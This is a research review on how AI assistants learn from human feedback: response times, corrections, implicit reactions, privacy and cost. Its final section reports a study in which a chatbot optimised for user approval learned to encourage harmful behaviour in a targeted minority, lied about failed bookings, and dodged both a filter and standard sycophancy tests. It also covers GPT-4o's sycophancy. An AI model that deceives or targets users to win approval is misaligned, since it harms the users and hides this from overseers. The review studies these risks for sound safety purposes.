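Questions can change what people think as well as reveal it. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested for this by comparing people who had talked to GPT-4 with people who had only written a paragraph. The two groups answered "yes" to each test case about equally often, which suggests that the conversations didn't consistently push people's answers in one direction. The comparison wouldn't reveal changes that cancelled out, and with 20 to 30 people per condition it could easily miss small ones.

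Blair and colleagues found clear signs that the dialogue influenced participants. In interviews, several said that the features the system suggested had made them reconsider what respect meant, and seven of the 21 went back to revise their comments. The researchers wanted this because they believed people form preferences about unfamiliar things by reflecting on them. But it makes the nine-point gain harder to interpret, because participants labelled the test scenes after the dialogue. Some may have applied criteria they picked up from it, which would make the transcript a better guide to their labels than to their original views.

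The moral graph is more exposed to this problem. GPT-4 wrote the stories about people changing their values, and the researchers had it make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's bias. A simple test of how much the writing matters would be to show other participants the same two values in a story where the change runs the opposite way.

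Questions about circumstances are probably safer than questions about values. A clinician may adopt a new idea of a good answer because an assistant suggested it, but is unlikely to change their mind about whether they are writing a leaflet. The risk there is omission. Somebody who answers "Are you a clinician?" truthfully may never mention the leaflet, because nobody asked who would read it. (Deliberate manipulation of users is a separate danger, covered later.)

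### Who replies?

Learning from ordinary use depends on the people who react, and they differ from those who don't. Suppose 80% of an assistant's users are laypeople who want a plain answer and 20% are clinicians who want a technical one, and the assistant chooses between the two answers at random. If half of the clinicians who get the plain answer complain, but only 5% of the laypeople who get the technical one do, then 71% of complaints will come from clinicians who want more detail, although most users want less.

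Recording who complained would largely fix the problem in this example, since the complaints within each group correctly show what that group wants. It wouldn't help if the few laypeople who complain want something different from the many who leave.

Real conversation logs are selected in several ways. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations that Kleine Buening and colleagues started with ended after one answer, so they contained no user reaction. Jin and colleagues kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, and tested on people with at least ten conversations. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, a language model judged that 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow. Those proportions may hold for people who sought out a free research chatbot, but they would poorly predict the preferences of the patients who ask about warfarin. Training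 on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten, but variety among people who give feedback provides no information about people who don't.

Praise is a particularly poor sample. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In their other dataset, from a site for comparing chatbots, much of the praise came from users encouraging a model to continue with something harmful. They therefore focused on learning from complaints.

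Politeness also misleads, because some people thank the assistant and give up. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's judgement only when the user could check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions instead of guessing. By that rule, a layperson's "thanks, that helps" is little evidence that advice about warfarin was right, but "I don't know what INR means" is good evidence that the advice was too technical.

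Some people who don't complain will still answer a clarifying question. For example, a layperson who would never object to a confusing answer may reply "it's for me" when the assistant asks who will read the answer.

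## What do actions and unspoken reactions add?

People react to what a system does even when they never complain or answer a question. For example, a layperson may rewrite a confusing answer about warfarin, hesitate over it or frown at it. Researchers have studied such feedback mostly with robots and simulated control tasks, where a person can demonstrate a movement or push a robot's arm into a better position.

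### Demonstrations, corrections and combinations

A training program can treat a physical correction like an edited answer, as a preference for the new path over the old one. A demonstration doesn't replace an earlier attempt, so the program has to supply the less preferred behaviour itself.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback on ten simulated tasks. Six of the tasks involved making a jointed body run, hop or swim, three involved driving on a road, and one involved a robot arm sweeping an object into place. A program generated all the feedback, about 10,000 items of each type, from the tasks' true rewards and from expert policies trained on those rewards.

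| Type | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Score a short clip of behaviour from 1 to 10 by its total reward |
| Comparison | Prefer whichever of two clips earned more, leaving out near-ties |
| Demonstration | Have an expert policy act from the clip's starting point, and treat the result as better than random behaviour |
| Correction | Treat the expert's clip as better than the original, if it earned more |
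| Description | Group similar moments together and give each group's average reward |
| Descriptive preference | Prefer whichever of two such groups has the higher average |

The researchers trained a reward model on each type of feedback and a policy on each reward model. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best policies, though demonstrations worked best on the swimming task. Other types matched or outperformed comparisons on many tasks. Descriptions were also the least affected when the researchers added random errors to the feedback. With fewer labels, however, comparisons remained fairly effective, while ratings and descriptions became noticeably less so.

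The success of descriptions is less impressive than it sounds, because a simulated description gives the average true reward for a small region of behaviour, which is almost exactly what the reward model is trained to predict. No person could supply 10,000 such numbers, and the researchers acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

Combining all six types had mixed results. The researchers averaged the six reward models' predictions, in one version giving less weight to the more uncertain ones. On one running task, the combination matched the best single type, but on a walking task it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. In an earlier, simpler trial on the running task, every pair of types that left out corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type in that trial, and including them made the combinations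 worse. So a developer probably gains more by choosing which types to combine than by collecting all of them.

All six types of feedback also came from a single reward function with no hidden context, so the experiment can't show whether a person's corrections reveal context that their comparisons don't. In the trial by Shaheen and colleagues, people's corrected routes contained no sign that they believed the ground was slippery.

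### How far to trust each type

A system that combines types also has to decide how much to trust each one. Someone may be good at recognising a safe route but clumsy at steering a robot along it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, therefore gave each type its own rationality coefficient, $\beta_k$, in the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues:

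$$P_k(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta_k r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}_k} e^{\beta_k r(c')}}$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the set of options for feedback of type $k$, and $r(c)$ is the reward of the behaviour that option $c$ stands for. For demonstrations, they applied the formula at every step, using the value of each possible action. Earlier work had usually set $\beta$ to 1 or another constant for every type.

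Suppose a person steers a robot over a red square. The robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses: crossing red is worth 2 points more to this person than going round, or 2 points less. With $\beta = 1$, the robot calculates an 88% chance that the person likes red squares. If the controls are slippery and the right value of $\beta$ is 0.1, the chance should be only 55%. Now suppose the person also compares two routes and picks the one that avoids red. If the robot uses $\beta = 1$ for both the steering and the comparison, they cancel out and the chance returns to 50%. If it uses 0.1 for the steering and 1 for the comparison, it calculates an 86% chance that the person dislikes red.

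Overestimating $\beta$ is usually worse than underestimating it. If a person always makes the best choice, the true reward function fits their choices as well as any other, whatever $\beta$ the system assumes. But if they choose an option worth $d$ points less than the best one, the system gives that choice a probability of at most $e^{-\beta d}$ under the true reward. A system that assumes a high $\beta$ can therefore reject the true reward function because of a single mistake.

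Ghosal and colleagues estimated $\beta$ by asking for feedback towards goals the system already knew. In simulations, using this estimate worked nearly as well as using the true value. It also helped when simulated people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moment of an experience, but not when they were overoptimistic about what would happen, so a single number for reliability can't account for every systematic bias.

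The best type of feedback to ask for also depends on $\beta$. Demonstrations were the most informative for reliable people, as one might expect, since a demonstrator chooses among all possible behaviours. For unreliable people, comparisons were more informative even when $\beta$ was the same for both types of feedback, because a careless demonstrator can end up showing behaviour that reveals nothing, while the system can choose two options that differ in a useful way. This is an argument against the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons.

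The researchers tested the idea on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five supplied goals. They deliberately used slippery controls to make the demonstrations difficult. Estimating $\beta$ separately improved learning from demonstrations, made little difference for comparisons, and helped most when the system chose which type to request. A study of seven people using deliberately difficult controls is weak evidence of how much this matters in ordinary use, but the principle is hard to dispute. The principle also implies that a record of feedback should include how the person gave it. For example, a rewrite that a clinician types on a phone between patients deserves less trust than the same clinician's choice between two finished answers.

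### How response time reveals the strength of a preference

People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they barely care. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold. If $v$ is the utility advantage of the technical answer and $b$ is the threshold, then

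$$P(\text{technical}) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

where $T$ is the decision time and $\tanh$ is a function that rises from −1 to 1. When $v$ is zero, the average time is $b^2$. As Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, point out, anyone who ignores the times is left with the Bradley-Terry model.

Let $b = 5$, with time in seconds. A clinician who prefers the technical answer by 1.0 chooses it more than 99.99% of the time, and so does a clinician who prefers it by 2.0. Their choices can't tell them apart, but the first takes 5 seconds on average and the second takes 2.5. Somebody indifferent takes 25. If $Z$ is +1 for a technical choice and −1 for a plain one, dividing the two averages recovers the strength:

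$$v = b\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) used this relationship to find a person's favourite option. The researchers fitted the model to three datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated each participant answering further questions. Adding response times to the choices consistently reduced errors. It helped most when preferences were strong and little when they were weak.

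The division requires repeated choices between the same options, but RLHF data usually has one judgement per pair from each person. Sawarni and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the average response time for each pair. They design the reward model's penalty so that small errors in the predicted times have almost no effect on the rewards. In theory, as preferences get stronger, the error grows exponentially when the model learns from choices alone, but far more slowly when it also uses response times.

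### Finding the average when nobody is identified

Response times could also help with the election problem. In the earlier example, the plain answer could win most comparisons because 80% of raters preferred it by 0.1, even though the clinicians preferred the technical answer by 1.0, which made it better on average by 0.12. With $b = 5$, the laypeople take about 23 seconds to decide and the clinicians take 5.

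Dividing the pooled averages doesn't fix this. It gives −0.04, which still favours the plain answer, because the laypeople's long deliberations dominate the average time. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found a method that does work. They weight each choice by its own time before averaging:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_b(t_i)$$

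Here $z_i$ is rater $i$'s choice (+1 or −1), $t_i$ is the time it took, and $w_b$ is a weight that is close to $b/t - 1/b$ for quick decisions. In the example, a choice made in 5 seconds gets a weight of 0.80 and one made in 23 seconds gets 0.04. Echenique and colleagues proved that the weighted choice of a person with preference $v$ averages exactly $v$, whatever $v$ is. The average is therefore right for any mixture of people, even if each person makes only one choice and nobody records who they are. The researchers estimate the threshold $b$ from the fastest responses in the data. With enough data, the method removes the worst-case loss of average utility that *Distortion of AI Alignment* established for choices alone.

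The result depends on everyone having the same threshold. If clinicians are used to deciding fast, the formula will overestimate how strongly they feel. The method also finds only the single answer that is best on average. A developer would learn from it that the technical answer is better overall, but a layperson who asked about warfarin would still get that answer. Unlike a profession field, response time measures how much a choice matters to someone, but it doesn't identify the person or their purpose.

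Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to model individual preferences. Their reward model uses a few of a new person's choices to predict the next one without retraining. They prove that with choices alone, the model will get some people's preferences wrong however many examples it has, and that adding response times removes this limitation. But the proof of failure covers a very simple one-layer network. Ordinary logistic regression could recover the same person's preferences from enough choices, so the failure comes more from the network than from missing information in the choices.

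### Do real response times help?

Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 98 people who had made nearly 14,000 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. Their estimate pointed in almost the same direction as the true average preference (a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is perfect), a small but consistent improvement over the 0.993 to 0.994 reached from choices alone.

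The one test on chatbot answers was discouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to put a bigger gap between two answers' scores when the annotator chose faster. It compares times only within one annotator's work, since some people read faster than others. The method needed 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley-Terry model when the times were simulated, but it did poorly with the real times in MultiPref.

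The researchers suspect the labelling procedure. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several qualities separately and justify their choices, so the recorded times included all of that work. If the researchers are right, asking for written reasons can spoil response time as a signal, unless the interface records the moment of choice separately. Response time also includes reading, and Sawarni and colleagues note that the time people need to take in the options may depend on the text. A layperson might spend a minute on the technical answer because it is hard to read, then reject it without hesitation.

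Agreement among MultiPref's four annotators per pair was a better guide to the strength of a preference than asking them directly. Ranking pairs by agreement raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, by 3.0 points. Asking people whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6, which could easily be chance. But using agreement this way loses context. If two clinicians prefer one warfarin answer and two laypeople prefer the other, the method records a weak preference, although all four may feel strongly.

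Developers could test response times further at little expense. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that even experiments that don't study timing usually have time stamps. Chatbot comparisons in which annotators only clicked would be a much fairer test than MultiPref.

### Faces, eyes and brain signals

A system can also learn about reward from the facial expressions of people who aren't trying to teach it. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was an early demonstration. Participants watched an agent perform a task badly while a camera recorded their faces, and the researchers trained a neural network to predict from these reactions how good or bad each event had been. They then used the network to rank events in recordings it hadn't trained on, improve the agent from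 live reactions, and evaluate a robot arm's movements in a different task.

Using facial reactions as feedback worked in a setting where viewers had little to react to except the agent. Someone reading about warfarin may grimace because serious bleeding is frightening, even if the answer is excellent. Someone else may be grimacing at a colleague. A facial expression shows that something matters to a person at that moment, which is a kind of utterance context, but the system needs other information to work out what it is.

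The same is true of brain signals. Scalp electrodes can detect a brief voltage change when a person notices an error, but the signal doesn't show which error it was or why it matters to that person. Gaze is more specific, since an eye tracker could show that a clinician spent most of their time looking at the sentence about platelets. The first use of eye tracking in preference learning may be the more modest one suggested in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits*, which is to discard response times from crowdworkers who weren't paying attention.

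### The same praise, early and late

What people praise also depends on how well the learner has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. After every step, participants moved a slider between punishment (−50) and reward (+50). The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds, it was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

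| Earlier behaviour | Average feedback on the first step of the third round |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Participants gave the same step mild praise if the dog had been bad and scolded it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

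$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi$ over the actions that policy $\pi$ would take.

Suppose a wrong answer about warfarin is worth 0, an accurate one is worth 6, and an accurate one that also names a safer painkiller is worth 10. Early in training, the assistant gives the wrong answer 90% of the time and the accurate one otherwise, so its average is 0.6 and the accurate answer has an advantage of +5.4. Later, it gives the best answer 90% of the time and the accurate one otherwise, so its average is 9.6 and the accurate answer has an advantage of −3.6. If a person's reactions match these advantages and a reward model treats them as scores for the same answer, they average out to 0.9, which describes neither stage. But if the developer has recorded the assistant's average at each stage, adding it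 back to the reaction gives 6 both times.

The theory only partly fits the dog experiment. A dog that had been alright and stayed alright should have received feedback near zero, but it got the lowest average, though not significantly lower than the good dog's. Participants seem to have punished it for failing to improve.

MacGlashan and colleagues built this dependence into an algorithm called COACH, which uses a person's feedback $f$ directly as the advantage:

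$$\Delta\theta \propto f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

In COACH, praise changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make an action more likely, and criticism makes it less likely. The trainer can stop praising a behaviour as the learner masters it, because the policy doesn't change without feedback. An older method, TAMER, treats feedback as a fixed score for each action, so a robot trained with it can unlearn a behaviour when the praise tapers off. COACH taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proved that a version of the algorithm settles on a solution if people's feedback equals the advantage.

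Timing matters here too, because people react to a robot's action 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, and a system that assumes the wrong delay would credit their feedback to the wrong action. COACH therefore credits feedback to an earlier action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended the method to deep neural networks, found that a delay of just over one second suited its task and trainers.

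Ratings and thumbs-up clicks depend on what users have come to expect, so an answer that delighted users of an early chatbot might annoy them now. Pairwise comparisons should suffer less from this problem because they supply their own point of reference. A developer who pools several years of clicks should at least record which model produced each answer. That record only approximates users' expectations, which come from the answers each person happens to have read. Someone who started using the assistant last week may praise what a long-standing user takes for granted.

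## What does richer feedback cost, and when does it do harm?

Recording which model produced an answer takes almost no effort, but people have to spend time supplying most other context. Much of that context is personal information that a system could misread or use against the person who gave it.

### How long people take

The table gives measured times for four tasks. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), people either compared two summaries of a passage or wrote one. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared chatbot answers, then watched a replay of their session and explained their choices aloud. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people compared long answers about a document, marked the passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons. In *Memento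 No More* (2025), experts wrote hints to correct an AI agent's mistakes.

| Task | Comparison | Richer feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of book passages | 4 minutes, including reading | 6.5 minutes to read the passage and write a summary |
| Answers in short conversations | 57 seconds | 275 to 309 seconds more to explain the choice |
| Long answers about a document | 419 seconds | 36 seconds more to mark passages and tick reasons |
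| An agent's failed attempts | not used | 19 minutes for each finished hint |

Suppose a comparison takes $T$ seconds, a critique takes $W$ more, and the critique teaches the reward model as much as $v$ further comparisons would. The critique is the better use of time if

$$\frac{1+v}{T+W} > \frac{1}{T}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad v > \frac{W}{T}$$

In the study by He and colleagues, an explanation has to be as useful as about five comparisons to justify the time it takes. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, it has to be less than a tenth as useful as one comparison, because annotators had already spent seven minutes reading and thinking. Short written comments probably fall in between. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people worked about a minute longer for each additional flaw they found.

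Measuring $v$ is harder. CH-Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite each disliked passage and trained on the improvements. Human judges would prefer the resulting model to one trained on the plain comparisons about 73% of the time. The margin is uncertain, but 9% more comparisons would probably not have made up the difference. Using critiques, Ye and Benton needed 3 to 10 times fewer assessments to match the results of training on an expert's scores, which would make each critique worth 2 to 9 extra scores. That is only a loose guide to $v$, because their expert was a language model, they compared critiques with scores rather than comparisons, and some of the reduction came from using a reward model at all.

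Comparisons also become less useful as they accumulate. He and colleagues had language models predict an annotator's next choice (one of two answers, or neutral) from up to eight earlier ones. Accuracy hardly rose after four examples. Including the annotator's spoken reasons raised accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% when annotators judged which answer was less harmful, and from 50.1% to 53.7% when they judged which was more helpful. This is direct evidence that reasons help predict individuals' choices, but the effect is small. On average, the method did no better than always predicting each person's most common choice.

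More detailed feedback can be worse. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge legal documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. Comparing two documents took less than half as long as scoring one against a detailed checklist, and it recovered the intended order far better (an average rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.15). Comparing may not save time on simple tasks. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in time between comparing captions and rating them, as both took about ten seconds, though only eight people took part.

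The price of feedback varies even more than the time it takes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a price of $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison, while the lawyers' time comes to about $16 per judgement at the rates Yang and colleagues assumed. A comment that takes a long time to write can still be worthwhile if it applies widely. The hints in *Memento No More* took 19 minutes each, but 24 of them, or 7.6 hours of work, were enough for a whole benchmark of office tasks.

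A long critique is rarely the quickest way to capture context, since answering "Who is going to read this?" takes a few seconds. Developers could ask short questions about the situation and save critiques for long or difficult answers that somebody has to read carefully anyway.

### Errors in turning words into rewards

A program has to convert people's written comments into rewards, and it makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model when its critiques overlapped with a person's, and they estimate that this signal was right 85.71% of the time. They blame the errors for a weaker reward model and unstable training. If a program reverses a fraction $\epsilon$ of verdicts at random, the average signal shrinks to $1-2\epsilon$ of its original size. With 14.3% of verdicts reversed, it shrinks to 0.71, and a developer needs about $1/0.71^2$, or twice, as much data to get the same precision.

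Extra data doesn't help if the errors are all in the same direction. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, asked Claude Opus to turn words such as "supportiveness" into marking criteria for an AI judge. The criteria for "social harmony" favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers trained a small Llama model on criteria for 20 such values, and on opposite criteria for comparison. Training on the original criteria produced inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% for the opposite criteria. The researchers had picked values likely to show the problem, and 20 random values shifted agreement in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a reasonable-sounding word can become a bad reward, but not how often this happens.

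Errors may also affect some people more than others. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten reward models on the same problems and answers, with the problems written in either Standard American English or African American Vernacular English. Eight of the ten scored the two versions differently. The differences were small, and their direction depended on the subject. Answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the problem was in Standard American English, while planning problems showed the reverse. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) gives examples of reward models that reversed their choice between two answers after researchers rewrote the text in African American English.

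Neither study tested how well a system interprets feedback written in a dialect. The closest evidence is that language models were 3.1 percentage points less accurate on the vernacular version of Elle's reasoning problems, although a separate model rated such pairs of texts as nearly identical in meaning. Small misspellings and translations lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. A model that reasons less well about a question in a dialect may also interpret a complaint in that dialect less well.

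If so, some people would have less influence over training than others. Suppose a program reverses the verdict in 5% of comments by fluent writers of standard English and 25% of comments by everyone else. By the formula above, a fluent writer's comment would count for 0.9 as much as a perfectly read one, and anyone else's for 0.5 as much. Fluent writers may also write more and give reasons that are easier to act on. No one seems to have published a measurement of whether articulate people gain influence in this way. Annotator selection can also favour them. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that Anthropic researchers chose annotators with strong writing skills because they expected them to have better judgement.

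The best remedy is to keep people's plain choices alongside their comments, because a click doesn't depend on how well somebody writes. A system can also show people its interpretation of their comments and let them correct it, as Klingefjord and colleagues did with their values cards. This takes more effort, but it would catch errors that average accuracy doesn't show. Developers should also measure how often the system misreads each group.

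### What a developer would have to store

Useful context is often sensitive. The comment "too technical, my mother has just started on warfarin" contains a relative's medical information. Removing the writer's name may not protect their privacy, because several comments under one anonymous number can together reveal who wrote them.

How long a developer needs the information depends on its use. The leaflet matters for one conversation, so the assistant can delete that detail afterward. A preference for technical answers stays useful as long as the clinician uses the assistant. Training is the strongest reason to keep the original comments, since a developer who deletes them can't reinterpret them when a better model arrives. Keeping only the extracted facts ("reader: patient") exposes less information but makes any extraction mistakes permanent.

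Some information isn't worth collecting. He et al. logged timed cursor movements, scrolling, text selections and keystrokes. Adding these logs to the annotators' choices lowered prediction accuracy from 48.9% to 45.7% for harmlessness and from 50.1% to 49.2% for helpfulness. Adding them also lowered accuracy when the models had the annotators' spoken reasons. In this experiment, discarding the logs would have protected people's privacy and improved the results. He et al. note that summaries, such as total reading time, might work better than raw events. For example, the response-time method of Echenique et al. needs only each choice and how long it took, not who made it.

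Another safeguard is to add deliberate errors. Suppose the software records whether each user is a clinician, and each record is correct with probability 75%, so no single record proves a user's profession. If 20% of users are clinicians, about 35% will be recorded as clinicians. A developer who knows the error rate can estimate the true share, but needs almost six times as many users to be as precise as without the errors.

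The loss is much larger when the system has to answer one person. Only 43% of the people recorded as clinicians would be clinicians. With the utilities used earlier (1.0 for clinicians who get the technical answer, 0.1 for laypeople who get the plain one), choosing each person's answer from an accurate record raises average utility by 0.20 over giving everyone the plain answer. With the altered records, the gain is 0.13, barely more than the 0.12 from giving everyone the technical answer.

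This is a simple case of differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can affect what others can learn from the result. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies the idea to users, not just single comparisons. The example suggests that such methods suit learning about groups but remove most of the benefit of knowing who is asking. To keep that benefit, it is probably better to let users state their situation when it matters and delete it afterwards.

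### When knowing the user helps a model win approval

Context helps a system predict which answer each person will like, but people sometimes like answers that harm them. Let $A(y,z)$ be the approval that answer $y$ gets from a person in situation $z$, and let $U(y,z)$ be how well it serves that person's aims. Training on thumbs-up clicks raises $A$. Giving the system $z$ can therefore help people when the answer with the highest $A$ also has the highest $U$, as when a clinician approves of a technical answer because it helps with a ward briefing.

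Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B as a therapy chatbot on feedback from simulated users. Most users approved of sound advice, but a minority approved when the chatbot encouraged something harmful, such as taking drugs. Each conversation included some background about the user. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background didn't say that these users were gullible.

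Suppose some users like sound advice, others like answers that encourage harm, and each user gives +1 to the kind they like and −1 to the other. Giving everyone sound advice scores 0.96 on average, while giving each group the kind it likes scores 1.00. Without any information about the user, a model that encouraged harm would lose far more approval than it gained, but with that information it can encourage harm only in users who like such answers and lose no approval.

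The safeguards did not work reliably. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in a booking task, where the chatbot had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, this filter stopped the lying, and the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one that targeted 2% of users.

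Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward harm reliably, so their results show that models can learn to target users, but not how often this would happen with real users. They also point out that paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them. Anonymity therefore offers some protection against manipulation, even though it also prevents a reward model from distinguishing the clinician from the layperson.

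A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Users in small-scale tests liked the update, although some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after its release started. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI also reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

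Later experiments suggest that the effect of stored user information varies greatly between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages that invited agreement with doubtful claims, and sent them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the invented user. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile had little effect, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked memory profiles to more agreement, with exceptions such as Llama 4 Scout. The near-zero result for Claude 4.6 Opus suggests that a model can receive a profile without flattering the user much more.

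Who gives the feedback matters too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers in their own conversations. It trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators to represent diverse values. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the contrast supports the worry that people who judge answers to their own requests will reward flattery.

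*PersistBench* (2026) identifies three kinds of stored information that encourage sycophancy: strong beliefs, preferences tied to someone's identity, and claims of expertise. In the warfarin example, the note "this user is a clinician" is a claim of expertise. It helps an assistant choose the right level of detail, but it may also make the assistant defer when the clinician is wrong. Because the same fact can help an assistant serve a person's aims in one answer and lead it to seek their approval in the next, a developer can't solve the problem just by sorting facts into safe and unsafe ones.

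It makes more sense to restrict how the assistant uses profiles. A profile can reasonably change an answer's vocabulary, length and examples, and sometimes its advice, but it shouldn't change what the assistant says is true. Developers can test this by sending the same question with different profiles and comparing the factual claims in the answers. The test will miss targeting that depends on a cue missing from the test profiles, but it can catch problems that don't show up in average approval. If the assistant drops the warning about bleeding when a profile says the user hates being told to see a doctor, it is using the profile to win approval.
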